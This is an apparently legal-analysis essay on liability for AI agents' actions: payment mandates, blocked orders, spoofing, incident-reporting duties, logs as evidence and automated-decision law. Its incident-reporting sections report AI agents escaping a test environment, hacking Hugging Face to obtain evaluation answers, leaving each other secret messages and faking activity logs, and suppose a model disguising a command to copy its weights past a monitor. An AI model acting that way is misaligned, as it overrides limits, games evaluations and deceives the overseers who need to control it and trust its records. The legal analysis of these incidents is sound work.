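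Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants at a June 2026 meeting thought the law had no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Several thought the problem was less new than it looked, because the law has long had trouble with human intermediaries. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the difficulty as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome.

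The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the gap is mainly European. PSD2 allows consent to a series of payments but does not explain how specific that consent must be. At the roundtable, someone imagined a user who sets a maximum of £200 and an agent that finds the product for £202. Paying that price would fall outside the user's consent, so the user would have a decent argument for a refund, particularly if the bank knew the limit. If the bank received only a correct login, it will reply that the user consented in the agreed form.

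Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that matches every instruction but leaves only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user would have refused the booking, but the payment falls within the permission they gave. There seems to be little reason for a bank to cover its customers' losses from bad choices made by their software, and a claim against the agent's provider is a better remedy.

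The argument that a payment was authorised is weaker if the user's permission was vague. Patel (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, distinguishes between authority to browse, compare, negotiate, spend, accept terms, renew and substitute. A user who clicked "connect your account" to compare prices did not obviously agree to the others.

Fraud against the agent is harder still. In the UK, banks must refund many consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Coyle points out that if the fraudster tricks the agent instead, the payment may count as authorised even though no human made a judgement. Concepts such as gross negligence are also hard to apply to software. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might extend the existing scheme by analogy, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the refund equally up to £85,000. Freshfields warns that total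 refunds could be significant because agents can make many payments quickly.

### What a signed mandate can prove

These disputes depend on what the user permitted, but the bank often cannot see that. 11:FS's *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce* explains that a payment by an agent can look like any other card transaction and may carry little information about the agent, the customer's permission or the limits of that permission. Blycha and colleagues describe the same problem between businesses, when a bank's payment agent deals with a corporate customer's treasury agent. Existing controls check the limits that each side configured, but the delegation that defines what the customer's agent may do is on paper, where neither agent can read it.

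The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to supply the missing record. In its first published version, the user can sign two kinds of mandate with a cryptographic key.

An intent mandate is a general instruction for purchases the agent will make while the user is away. It can specify acceptable merchants or products, whether the goods must be refundable, and an expiry date. The agent writes the mandate's description in ordinary language, and the user confirms it.

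A cart mandate covers one basket. The merchant signs the exact contents and price, and the user then approves that basket. If the price changes after that, the old signature no longer matches and the user has to approve again.

A signed basket is good evidence that the user consented to a particular payee, amount and set of goods. It does not prove that the user read the screen, or that the person holding the phone was the user. The general instruction shows only that someone with the user's key accepted a description, not that the description matched what the user had asked for or that a later purchase fits it. "Monitors for the new office at up to £200 each" fits an order for 100 monitors or for 1,000. A general instruction with a firm total of £20,000 would be much more useful to the company, because the £200,000 payment would clearly exceed that total.

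Who holds the signing key also affects what a signature proves. In *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, See and Tan (2026) propose a design in which a signature authorises a transfer of stablecoins, digital tokens intended to hold the value of an ordinary currency. If the agent can sign by itself, a valid signature shows that the transfer came from the right wallet, but not that a person approved it.

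Logs record some of what the mandates leave out. The Future of Privacy Forum says providers could use them to show that a user authorised the agent. Patel warns, however, that a company may know its agent took sensible steps and still be unable to prove that the user authorised the outcome. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a system that combines signed permissions with a separate check that blocks any action outside them. The system also records each step so that later changes to the record can be detected. The paper sets out a plan for testing the system but reports no results.

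Keeping better records does not by itself shift the loss to someone else. Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers of payment agents to authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Compliance will probably protect them from Visa's fines, but not from customers' claims. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* finds that the card networks have not yet shifted liability for agents' purchases, though American Express has promised to back purchases that its cardholders make through registered agents.

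### The £200,000 payment

Suppose the purchasing agent instructs the bank to pay the supplier £200,000, when the company meant to pay £20,000. The table compares a bank in New York with one in London, assuming an immediate payment and no special terms in the company's agreement with its bank.

| When the company notices | New York, under article 4A | London, under the 2017 regulations |
|---|---|---|
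| The draft is waiting for the clerk | The clerk can reject it; the bank has no order | The same |
| The bank has the order but has not executed it | The company can cancel if the bank still has time to act | Too late, unless the bank agrees |
| The bank has executed the order, but the supplier's bank has not accepted it | The company's bank must normally agree, and must cancel its own order to the next bank | The company's bank can ask for the money back |
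| The supplier has the money | The supplier's bank must normally agree too, and the law allows it only for an unauthorised order or certain mistakes | The supplier ordinarily has to agree |

The London payment therefore reaches its commit point when the bank receives the order. The New York company has a little longer to stop its payment, but if the payment is instant, that time can run out almost at once. In an interview for EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026), Vladyslav Kolodistyi warns that money that arrives in ten seconds on a Sunday cannot be recalled on Monday.

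Once the bank has executed the order, the company will first seek a refund from the bank. If the agent used the right credentials and the bank followed the agreed procedure, the company will probably not get one in New York, and a London bank will argue that the company consented in the agreed form. A written limit could change the result. If the company had told its New York bank to refuse any payment above £50,000 without the clerk's confirmation, the bank could not rely on having verified the order. It could still argue that the agent's order was the company's own and so authorised, but that argument would be awkward because the company had told it not to accept such orders.

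Article 4A has a separate rule for mistakes. If the company and its bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the company followed it while the bank did not, the company need not pay more than it intended. But the company must prove that the bank would have caught the error by following the procedure. The bank would then bear the £180,000 and have to try to recover it from the supplier.

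Without such a procedure, the company must pursue the supplier itself, and its chance of recovering the money depends on how many monitors the agent ordered. If the agent ordered 100 and added a zero only to the payment, the supplier received £180,000 it was not owed, and the company can normally claim that back. Overpayment is also one of the mistakes for which article 4A allows a payment to be cancelled after the supplier's bank has accepted it, if the banks agree. But if the agent ordered 1,000 monitors and the contract stands, the company owed £200,000 and has not overpaid. It would first have to get out of the contract under the law of mistake. Creditors can also have a defence when somebody accidentally pays them money they are owed, which Citibank had to litigate after mistakenly paying Revlon's lenders.

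The London company could have had its agent schedule every payment two business days ahead. It could then have revoked each payment until the end of the day before it was due, so a clerk who checked the queue each afternoon could have stopped the £200,000 payment.

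## Does an action that was blocked or rejected have legal consequences?

If the clerk stops the £200,000 payment in the queue, the company owes nobody anything because of it. The same is true of the order for 1,000 monitors. A supplier that never received the order has no offer to accept and has lost nothing that a court could compensate. The company may have set up its agent very carelessly, but a negligence claim requires a loss as well as carelessness.

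The exceptions mostly come from outside contract law. Criminal law punishes some attempts, and an agent can do harm while preparing an order that never goes out. Financial regulators ban certain orders that never lead to a trade, and some AI statutes require reports of events that hurt nobody. A court may also read the log of blocked actions after a later loss.

### Whose attempt was it?

The American hacking statute at issue in *Amazon v Perplexity*, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, also covers anyone who "attempts to commit an offense" under it. The maximum sentence for an attempt is generally the same as for a completed offence. For some offences the sentence depends on the size of the harm, which for an attempt means the harm it would have caused "if completed".

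Suppose the purchasing agent is looking for the supplier's lowest price and finds an old password for the supplier's internal pricing database. It drafts a call to log in, and the company's permission layer blocks the call. To prove an attempted crime in a federal case, prosecutors normally have to show that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. If a purchasing manager told the agent to break into the database, the manager intended the crime, and handing the job to a capable agent may well be a substantial step. The block would not help the manager much, just as a burglar caught at the window by a guard has still attempted a burglary.

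If the manager only asked for a good price, nobody intended a break-in. The Ninth Circuit read "whoever" in this statute to mean a person, so the agent cannot be the one who made the attempt. Carelessness by the manager or the provider is not enough for an attempt. Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts presume software intends the foreseeable results of its acts. That would supply the missing intent, but they wrote mostly about civil wrongs, and a court would be much more reluctant to convict someone on a presumed intention. A manager who learns that the agent keeps trying passwords and leaves it running is a harder case. Knowing about the attempts is different from intending them, though a jury might infer intent from that knowledge.

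English law can apply at an earlier stage. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. The access need not succeed, and the computer that performs the function can be the person's own. On that wording, a manager who orders a break-in might commit the offence as soon as the agent starts work, even if the permission layer then blocks it, but a manager who never intended a break-in has still committed no crime.

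If an agent's login request reaches a supplier's system and the system refuses it, the request is an executed action that failed. Under the U.S. Code, the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage counts towards the $5,000 loss that a civil claim usually needs. A supplier that pays an investigator $8,000 to check what happened could meet that threshold even though the agent obtained no data. The supplier would still have to prove a violation, which requires showing that someone acted intentionally.

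### Harm done before the block

A blocked order is often the last step in a run whose earlier steps all succeeded. Each file the agent opened and each message it sent is a separate action, and blocking the order does not undo any of them.

The folder of rival suppliers' quotes is an example. Article 4 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes it unlawful to use a trade secret in breach of a duty that limits its use. The suppliers gave the company their prices so that it could consider their offers. If the agent used them to work out how far it could push down another supplier's price, the company may have breached that duty before the agent drafted the order, and a rival could complain even if the spending limit then blocked the order.

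Personal data has stricter rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, includes "retrieval" and "consultation" in its definition of processing, so opening a file counts. If the agent pasted a list of employees' names and home addresses into an outside search tool to plan deliveries, the company might have to notify the regulator within 72 hours under article 33, unless the disclosure was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Österreichische Post* (2023), the employees could claim compensation only if they suffered damage, but the damage would not have to be serious. Regulators can impose fines without proof of damage.

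The supplier can also lose money before any order exists. For example, it might turn away another customer because the agent emailed to ask it to hold 1,000 monitors. Whether the supplier can recover that loss depends on what the email promised or stated and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. A clerk who sees only the final order would not know about the email.

### Orders placed in order to be cancelled

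On American futures exchanges, an order that never trades can be illegal. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has banned "spoofing", which it defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply might place large orders to sell, so that others expect the price to fall. When it falls, the trader buys and cancels the sell orders.

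On an exchange, an order is "executed" when it is matched with another order and becomes a trade. The software that placed the order has finished its action earlier, when the order reaches the exchange and other traders can see it. A spoofing order is therefore an executed action of the software even if it never trades, and the wrong lies in communicating a false message. If a trading firm's own controls stop the order before it reaches the exchange, the firm has made no bid and misled nobody. A control that stops only part of an order, as Citigroup's did in a 2022 trading error, leaves the rest on the market.

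Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the ban, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v Coscia* (2017). Software placed and cancelled the orders within fractions of a second, but his intent was fairly easy to prove because he had commissioned the software. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy".

A trading agent that learns from its own profits might find the same tactic without anyone asking for it. Prosecutors would then have no such programmer to call as a witness. The firm's position would get worse if its staff noticed the pattern and kept the agent running. The judges in *Quoine* similarly considered what the person running the software learned. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids part of the problem because its article 12 covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals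 about supply, demand or price. An EU regulator can rely on that effect without finding a person who planned it.

### Which near misses must developers report?

Several recent AI laws require companies to report incidents to the government, and they disagree about whether something has to go wrong first. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

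- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An action that a rule stopped in time ordinarily leads to none of them. The item on fundamental rights is the broadest, because it requires a breach of the law but not an injury. If an AI system unlawfully opened patients' files before its final step was blocked, that access might fall within it.

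California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025): theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

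The remaining kind requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Suppose a model disguises a command to copy its own weights to an outside server, and a monitor blocks the command. The developer may still have to report the episode, because the text does not appear to require that the deception worked.

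New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and an Illinois statute define the term in the same four parts. Lawmakers amended the New York act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act, article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
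| Can a blocked action count? | Ordinarily no | Only if the model deceived its developer and the other conditions are met | The same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after learning of the incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cooley, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The rules for systems on the Act's main list, which includes uses in hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it probably has little to apply to until then. Freshfields notes that providers of general-purpose models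 with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

None of these laws would require anyone to report the blocked monitor order. The purchasing company has not trained a frontier model, and buying office equipment is not a high-risk use.

#### The Hugging Face test

An incident in July 2026 was an early test of the California definition. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment when agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the evaluation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that OpenAI was required to report this. They thought the agents might have used deception, but outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation was designed to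 measure hacking on a set task, so an attack on a real company was arguably outside what it was meant to elicit. Arnold and Llerena considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition to meet.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Late that month, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue than it was at the hearing, but the condition about catastrophic risk still has to be met.

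The law requires a report only if an event involved both deception and greater risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether either was present without first investigating. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, including some that cause no harm. OpenAI itself has called for California to strengthen SB 53, Chen (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

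### The log as evidence

Many more companies will see records of their software agents' blocked actions used as evidence in a later lawsuit. In the United States, the other side can usually demand relevant records before trial. English courts can require a party to disclose documents that damage its own case.

A claimant would use the log of blocked actions to show that the company knew, or should have known, that its agent was dangerous. Rule 404(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence limits the use of earlier acts to prove character, but allows them as evidence of other things, including knowledge. Courts tend to ask how closely the earlier incidents resemble the one in dispute. Ten blocked orders for too many monitors are good evidence that the company had notice that its agent gets quantities wrong, but they have little bearing on whether the agent would leak a customer's address.

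California makes this kind of argument in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". These are allegations, and the earlier escapes apparently succeeded, which makes them stronger warnings than blocked actions. But the state's wording covers a company that missed the signs as well as one that saw them, so not reading the log would not be a complete defence.

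OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If every lab does have the problem, that could help OpenAI in a dispute about carelessness, because it may have been no less careful than its competitors. But it could also help California, because OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

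A log can also help the company. It may show that the spending limit worked, that staff reviewed each block, and that they corrected the agent's instructions after the third. Without records, the company would have to rely on its employees' memories.

### Would exposure make companies log less?

There is a policy argument that the law should treat these logs with some care:

1. A log of blocked actions is often the best record of what an agent would do without its controls.
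2. Claimants and regulators can use that log to prove that a company knew of a danger.
3. Companies that expect this will record less or investigate less.
4. If the law banned any use of the logs, companies could ignore repeated warnings without legal risk.
5. The law should therefore protect companies for recording and reporting blocked actions, and still hold them responsible for failing to respond.

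The claim that companies will record less is the easiest to doubt. Developers need logs to fix their software, and a company without them can still be held liable for what it should have known. Deleting logs once a lawsuit is likely is even riskier. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party does this to keep the logs from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months.

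The claim that companies will investigate less is more convincing. A company can keep every log and still never ask anyone to count the blocked actions or write a memo about them. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that a company has a reason to do a poor risk assessment if a duty to report arises only after the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

OpenAI's conduct after the attack fits this worry but doesn't prove it. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Fear of liability would explain this,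 but so would a wish to protect trade secrets or security. Now that the number has appeared in a lawsuit, other developers' lawyers may advise them not to count such incidents.

Companies are more likely to ignore warnings they could not be sued over when other people would suffer the harm. The purchasing company has a strong reason to fix an agent that keeps trying to order too many monitors, because it would have to pay for them. It has less reason to fix an agent whose mistakes would harm strangers, so a complete ban on using the logs would do the most damage in such cases.

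#### What pilots get for reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses in AI as events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Aviation already protects people who report its near misses. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn from.

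The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish people, except for reports about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the person had no other violations in the previous five years. This protection does not prevent an injured passenger from suing.

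Some of this would transfer to AI. NASA cannot take away a pilot's licence, and an AI scheme could similarly send reports to a body that does not enforce the rules. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it contains no promise like the FAA's, and the Attorney General can pass reports to other state agencies.

Other features would transfer badly. A pilot reports personally and has a licence to protect, whereas a company mainly worries about being sued by someone outside the scheme. Pilots also decide which events are worth reporting, while a busy coding agent could hit a deny rule hundreds of times a day, nearly always over something trivial. If companies reported every block, the important ones would be hard to find. It would make more sense to protect reports about a pattern, or about a block that revealed something new, and to withdraw the protection if the company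 then did nothing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, which would also reduce the volume.

### Fifty blocked orders and one that gets through

In variant (a), where the spending limit stops the draft, the company is not liable to anyone unless the agent misused the rival quotes or sent an earlier email. The blocked draft leaves one line in the company's log, which is weak evidence about the next order.

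In variant (b), the clerk has seen the order. If noticing bad orders is part of the clerk's job, a court will usually treat the company as knowing what the clerk learned, even if the clerk clicked "reject" and told no one. The company then cannot argue that the warning sat unread in a file.

Suppose the limit blocks fifty orders over three months, each for about ten times the intended quantity. Then someone adds a misplaced allow rule that lets the fifty-first order through, and the supplier accepts it.

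The fifty blocked orders still create no contracts, but they weaken the company's best arguments for escaping the contract created by the fifty-first. The company would struggle to argue under article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law that it could not reasonably have expected a fifty-first order of the same kind. An American court might also decide that the company accepted the risk of the mistake by carrying on when it knew of the fault. The log does not help the supplier show that it was unaware of the mistake, because that depends on what the supplier could see.

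The company could reply that fifty successful blocks gave it good reason to trust the limit. This argument has some merit, particularly if the failure came from a new configuration error unrelated to earlier orders. But even if the fifty tests were independent, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rule that misses nearly 6% of bad orders.

The timing of blocked attempts could affect the legal result more than their number. A blocked agent may try again repeatedly, so fifty log entries could come from a single minute one night. A court would probably treat those as a single warning, and a company that had not yet seen it the next morning would have a fair excuse. After three months, the company would need to explain what it did about the entries.

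If the company sent the first ten log entries to the agent's provider and asked for a fix, the same record would help the company in a claim against the provider, because the provider could no longer say it didn't know about the fault. The provider would answer that the company also knew and kept the agent running for another forty orders.

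## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

A draft order for monitors binds nobody while it stays in the clerk's queue, but a low score or ranking may settle someone's loan or job application before anybody signs the refusal. Some laws therefore treat a system's recommendation about a person as a decision. They often put the duty on the company that supplied the recommendation, even if its customer made the final choice.

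### The credit score in the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the result.

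SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the past behavior of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

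The CJEU disagreed. It thought the word "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Since the score played a "determining role" in the bank's choice, producing it was already a decision about OQ.

On this reasoning, the decision happens when SCHUFA's software produces the score, before the bank does anything, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal would not help SCHUFA. For the score not to count as the decision, the employee would have to weigh it against other factors often enough that it no longer determined the outcome. The judgment gives no percentage for how often that must be.

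The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ, and the bank could not do so because it generally doesn't know the method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU added that people in OQ's position are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

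Austria's data protection authority has since applied article 22 to both companies in such a chain, a credit agency and an energy supplier. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a customer whose online application to the supplier was confirmed, then rejected about a minute later. The authority found that no human had taken part in the rejection. In September 2025 it barred the credit agency, KSV1870, from calculating the customer's score and passing it on for automated decisions without consent.

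### What a human has to add

A company can avoid article 22 by having a person make the decision, but European regulators' joint guidelines say that it cannot do so by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply a computer's results without influencing them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

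The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives the most concrete test of whether a review is possible. Its example is a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. The reviewer would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, which is not feasible however well qualified they are. The regulator also asks whether the employer limits how many results a reviewer may dispute, or makes trouble for reviewers who do so.

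The Dutch regulator puts more weight on what the reviewer is allowed to consider. Its consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A human assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If the assessor has no room to take such things into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. In another example, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its assessors not to favour policyholders too often, which gives them a reason not to use their power to change a result. The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025.

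Under UK statute, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that new articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK's version of article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new articles generally allow automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the old article banned them with exceptions.

The UK regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), rules out several shortcuts:

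- **Spot checks.** If a person reviews 40 decisions out of 400, the other 360 have had no human involvement.
- **Late review.** The person must look at the decision before the company applies it, while they can still change it.
- **Human design.** Building the system does not count, because that happens long before any particular decision.

The ICO also thinks some automatic outcomes are not the system's decisions. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop made that choice and its software just applies it. On the same view, the £10,000 threshold in the purchasing company's software is the company's decision. But a system does make a decision when it assesses whether a tenant is risky from their payment history and reviews by past landlords.

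#### Will the EU change article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed wording to confirm that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. The proposal was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the proposal, welcomed its removal.

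The AI part of the package, which postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk rules, moved faster than the data protection part. Negotiators provisionally agreed the AI part on 7 May, and in June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two parts as having "diverged sharply". Under either version of article 22, a company would have to know whether its decisions rest "solely" on automated processing. The Commission's wording would mostly make solely automated decisions easier to justify.

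### Mobley v Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who reports having anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

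According to Appalach AI's summary in *Workday AI Hiring Class Action*, Workday replied that it was just a software vendor, and that the employers should be responsible for the decisions because they made them. SCHUFA had made much the same argument about the banks.

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, let the main claims go ahead in July 2024. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's legal agents as well as the employer. According to Mobley, employers had delegated to Workday the job of deciding which applicants go forward, which employers traditionally do themselves. Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ICO makes nearly the same distinction in its payment card example.

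Her ruling also resembles the SCHUFA judgment in its concern about gaps in liability. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid such gaps, and notes that the federal agency that enforces these laws supported Mobley's theory. But Lin asked what job the customers had handed over, while the CJEU asked how closely customers follow the output. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so the ruling does not establish how Workday's software works.

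In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age discrimination claim. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that she thought Workday's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation. That seems like common sense. If a recruiter interviews the top 20 of 400 applicants, the person ranked 300th has lost the job even though no one pressed "reject". But Workday's customers do not all use the software the same way, and Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some can switch features on or off. Lin considered such differences unimportant for sending notices, but they may matter more once there is evidence and Workday can ask her to reconsider.

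Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join. Workday argued in January that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over a practice that merely has a worse effect on older people. Two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way, according to HR Dive, but Lin refused to dismiss the claim. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the effect of the March order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

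Lin went further in June 2026. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that she rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable under California's employment discrimination statute if the employer using its software would not be. She reasoned that a company that performs employment functions for an employer can be directly liable for its own discrimination. She also let applicants from outside California use the statute, since they allege that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations there. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and removed allegations about Workday's hiring of its own staff. She did not decide whether the software discriminates.

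If a recruiter follows a discriminatory ranking, the employer has still used a discriminatory hiring practice, and the applicant can sue the employer too.

### Advice that a doctor can check

American law on medical software has the most explicit rule about recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians, and the FDA explains the exemption in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

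A program must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, whether or not that information is about a patient. It must support or advise a health care professional, so an app that advises patients directly does not qualify. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

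Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic. If it shows the doctor the test results and treatment guideline it used, the doctor can check the reasoning, and the program may be exempt from regulation as a device. If it shows only the drug's name, the doctor has to trust it, and the FDA will probably treat it as a device. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers disclose, among other things, the intended patients, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how they developed and validated the algorithm.

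According to the National Law Review, the FDA now also considers how urgent the clinician's decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. A doctor choosing next week's treatment can read a page of reasons, but a doctor with two minutes in an emergency probably can't. Automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a computer's suggestions, makes this worse, and Cooley's summary of the guidance names it in the title, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

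In 2022 the FDA wanted exempt software to offer clinicians more than one option. Under its new guidance, the agency will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, according to Hooper Lundy, another law firm. This is sensible, because adding inappropriate options would not help a clinician decide. But a policy of not enforcing a rule is weaker than an exemption, because the agency can reverse its policy without Congress.

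The exemption depends on what the maker intends the software for, so a product does not lose it merely because doctors accept every suggestion without reading the reasons. The exemption does not protect those doctors from negligence claims.

### Four tests

No statute contains all four of the tests below, and the three bodies of law do not give them equal weight.

| | Article 22 | *Mobley* | FDA exemption |
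|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the person depart from the proposal? | Very important in SCHUFA | Could show who really did the screening | Not a condition |
| Can the person see its basis? | Regulators expect it | Not yet an issue | The main condition |
| Is there time to judge? | Regulators expect enough for each case | A rejection within the hour suggests there was no review | The FDA considers it |
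| Who has the power to refuse? | The reviewer must have it and be free to use it | Employers' power has not got Workday out of the case | The clinician |

The power to refuse a recommendation is the easiest of these to write into a contract or a job description, but it has the least effect on its own. SCHUFA's customers could lend to anyone they liked, and Workday's could interview anyone.

### The clerk with 400 orders

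None of these laws applies to the order for 1,000 monitors, because the order doesn't involve a patient, a job applicant or the evaluation of any individual. Suppose instead the company sells refurbished monitors to the public on instalment plans. A software agent examines each customer's payment history and proposes to accept or refuse the order, and a clerk in Madrid has to approve 400 of its proposals a day. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what article 22 covers.

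In an eight-hour day without breaks, the clerk has 72 seconds for each order. That could be enough for a short file with a clear payment record, but not for a disputed debt or a customer who has just changed their name. If the screen shows only a score and the word "refuse", more time would not help much, because the clerk would have nothing else to examine.

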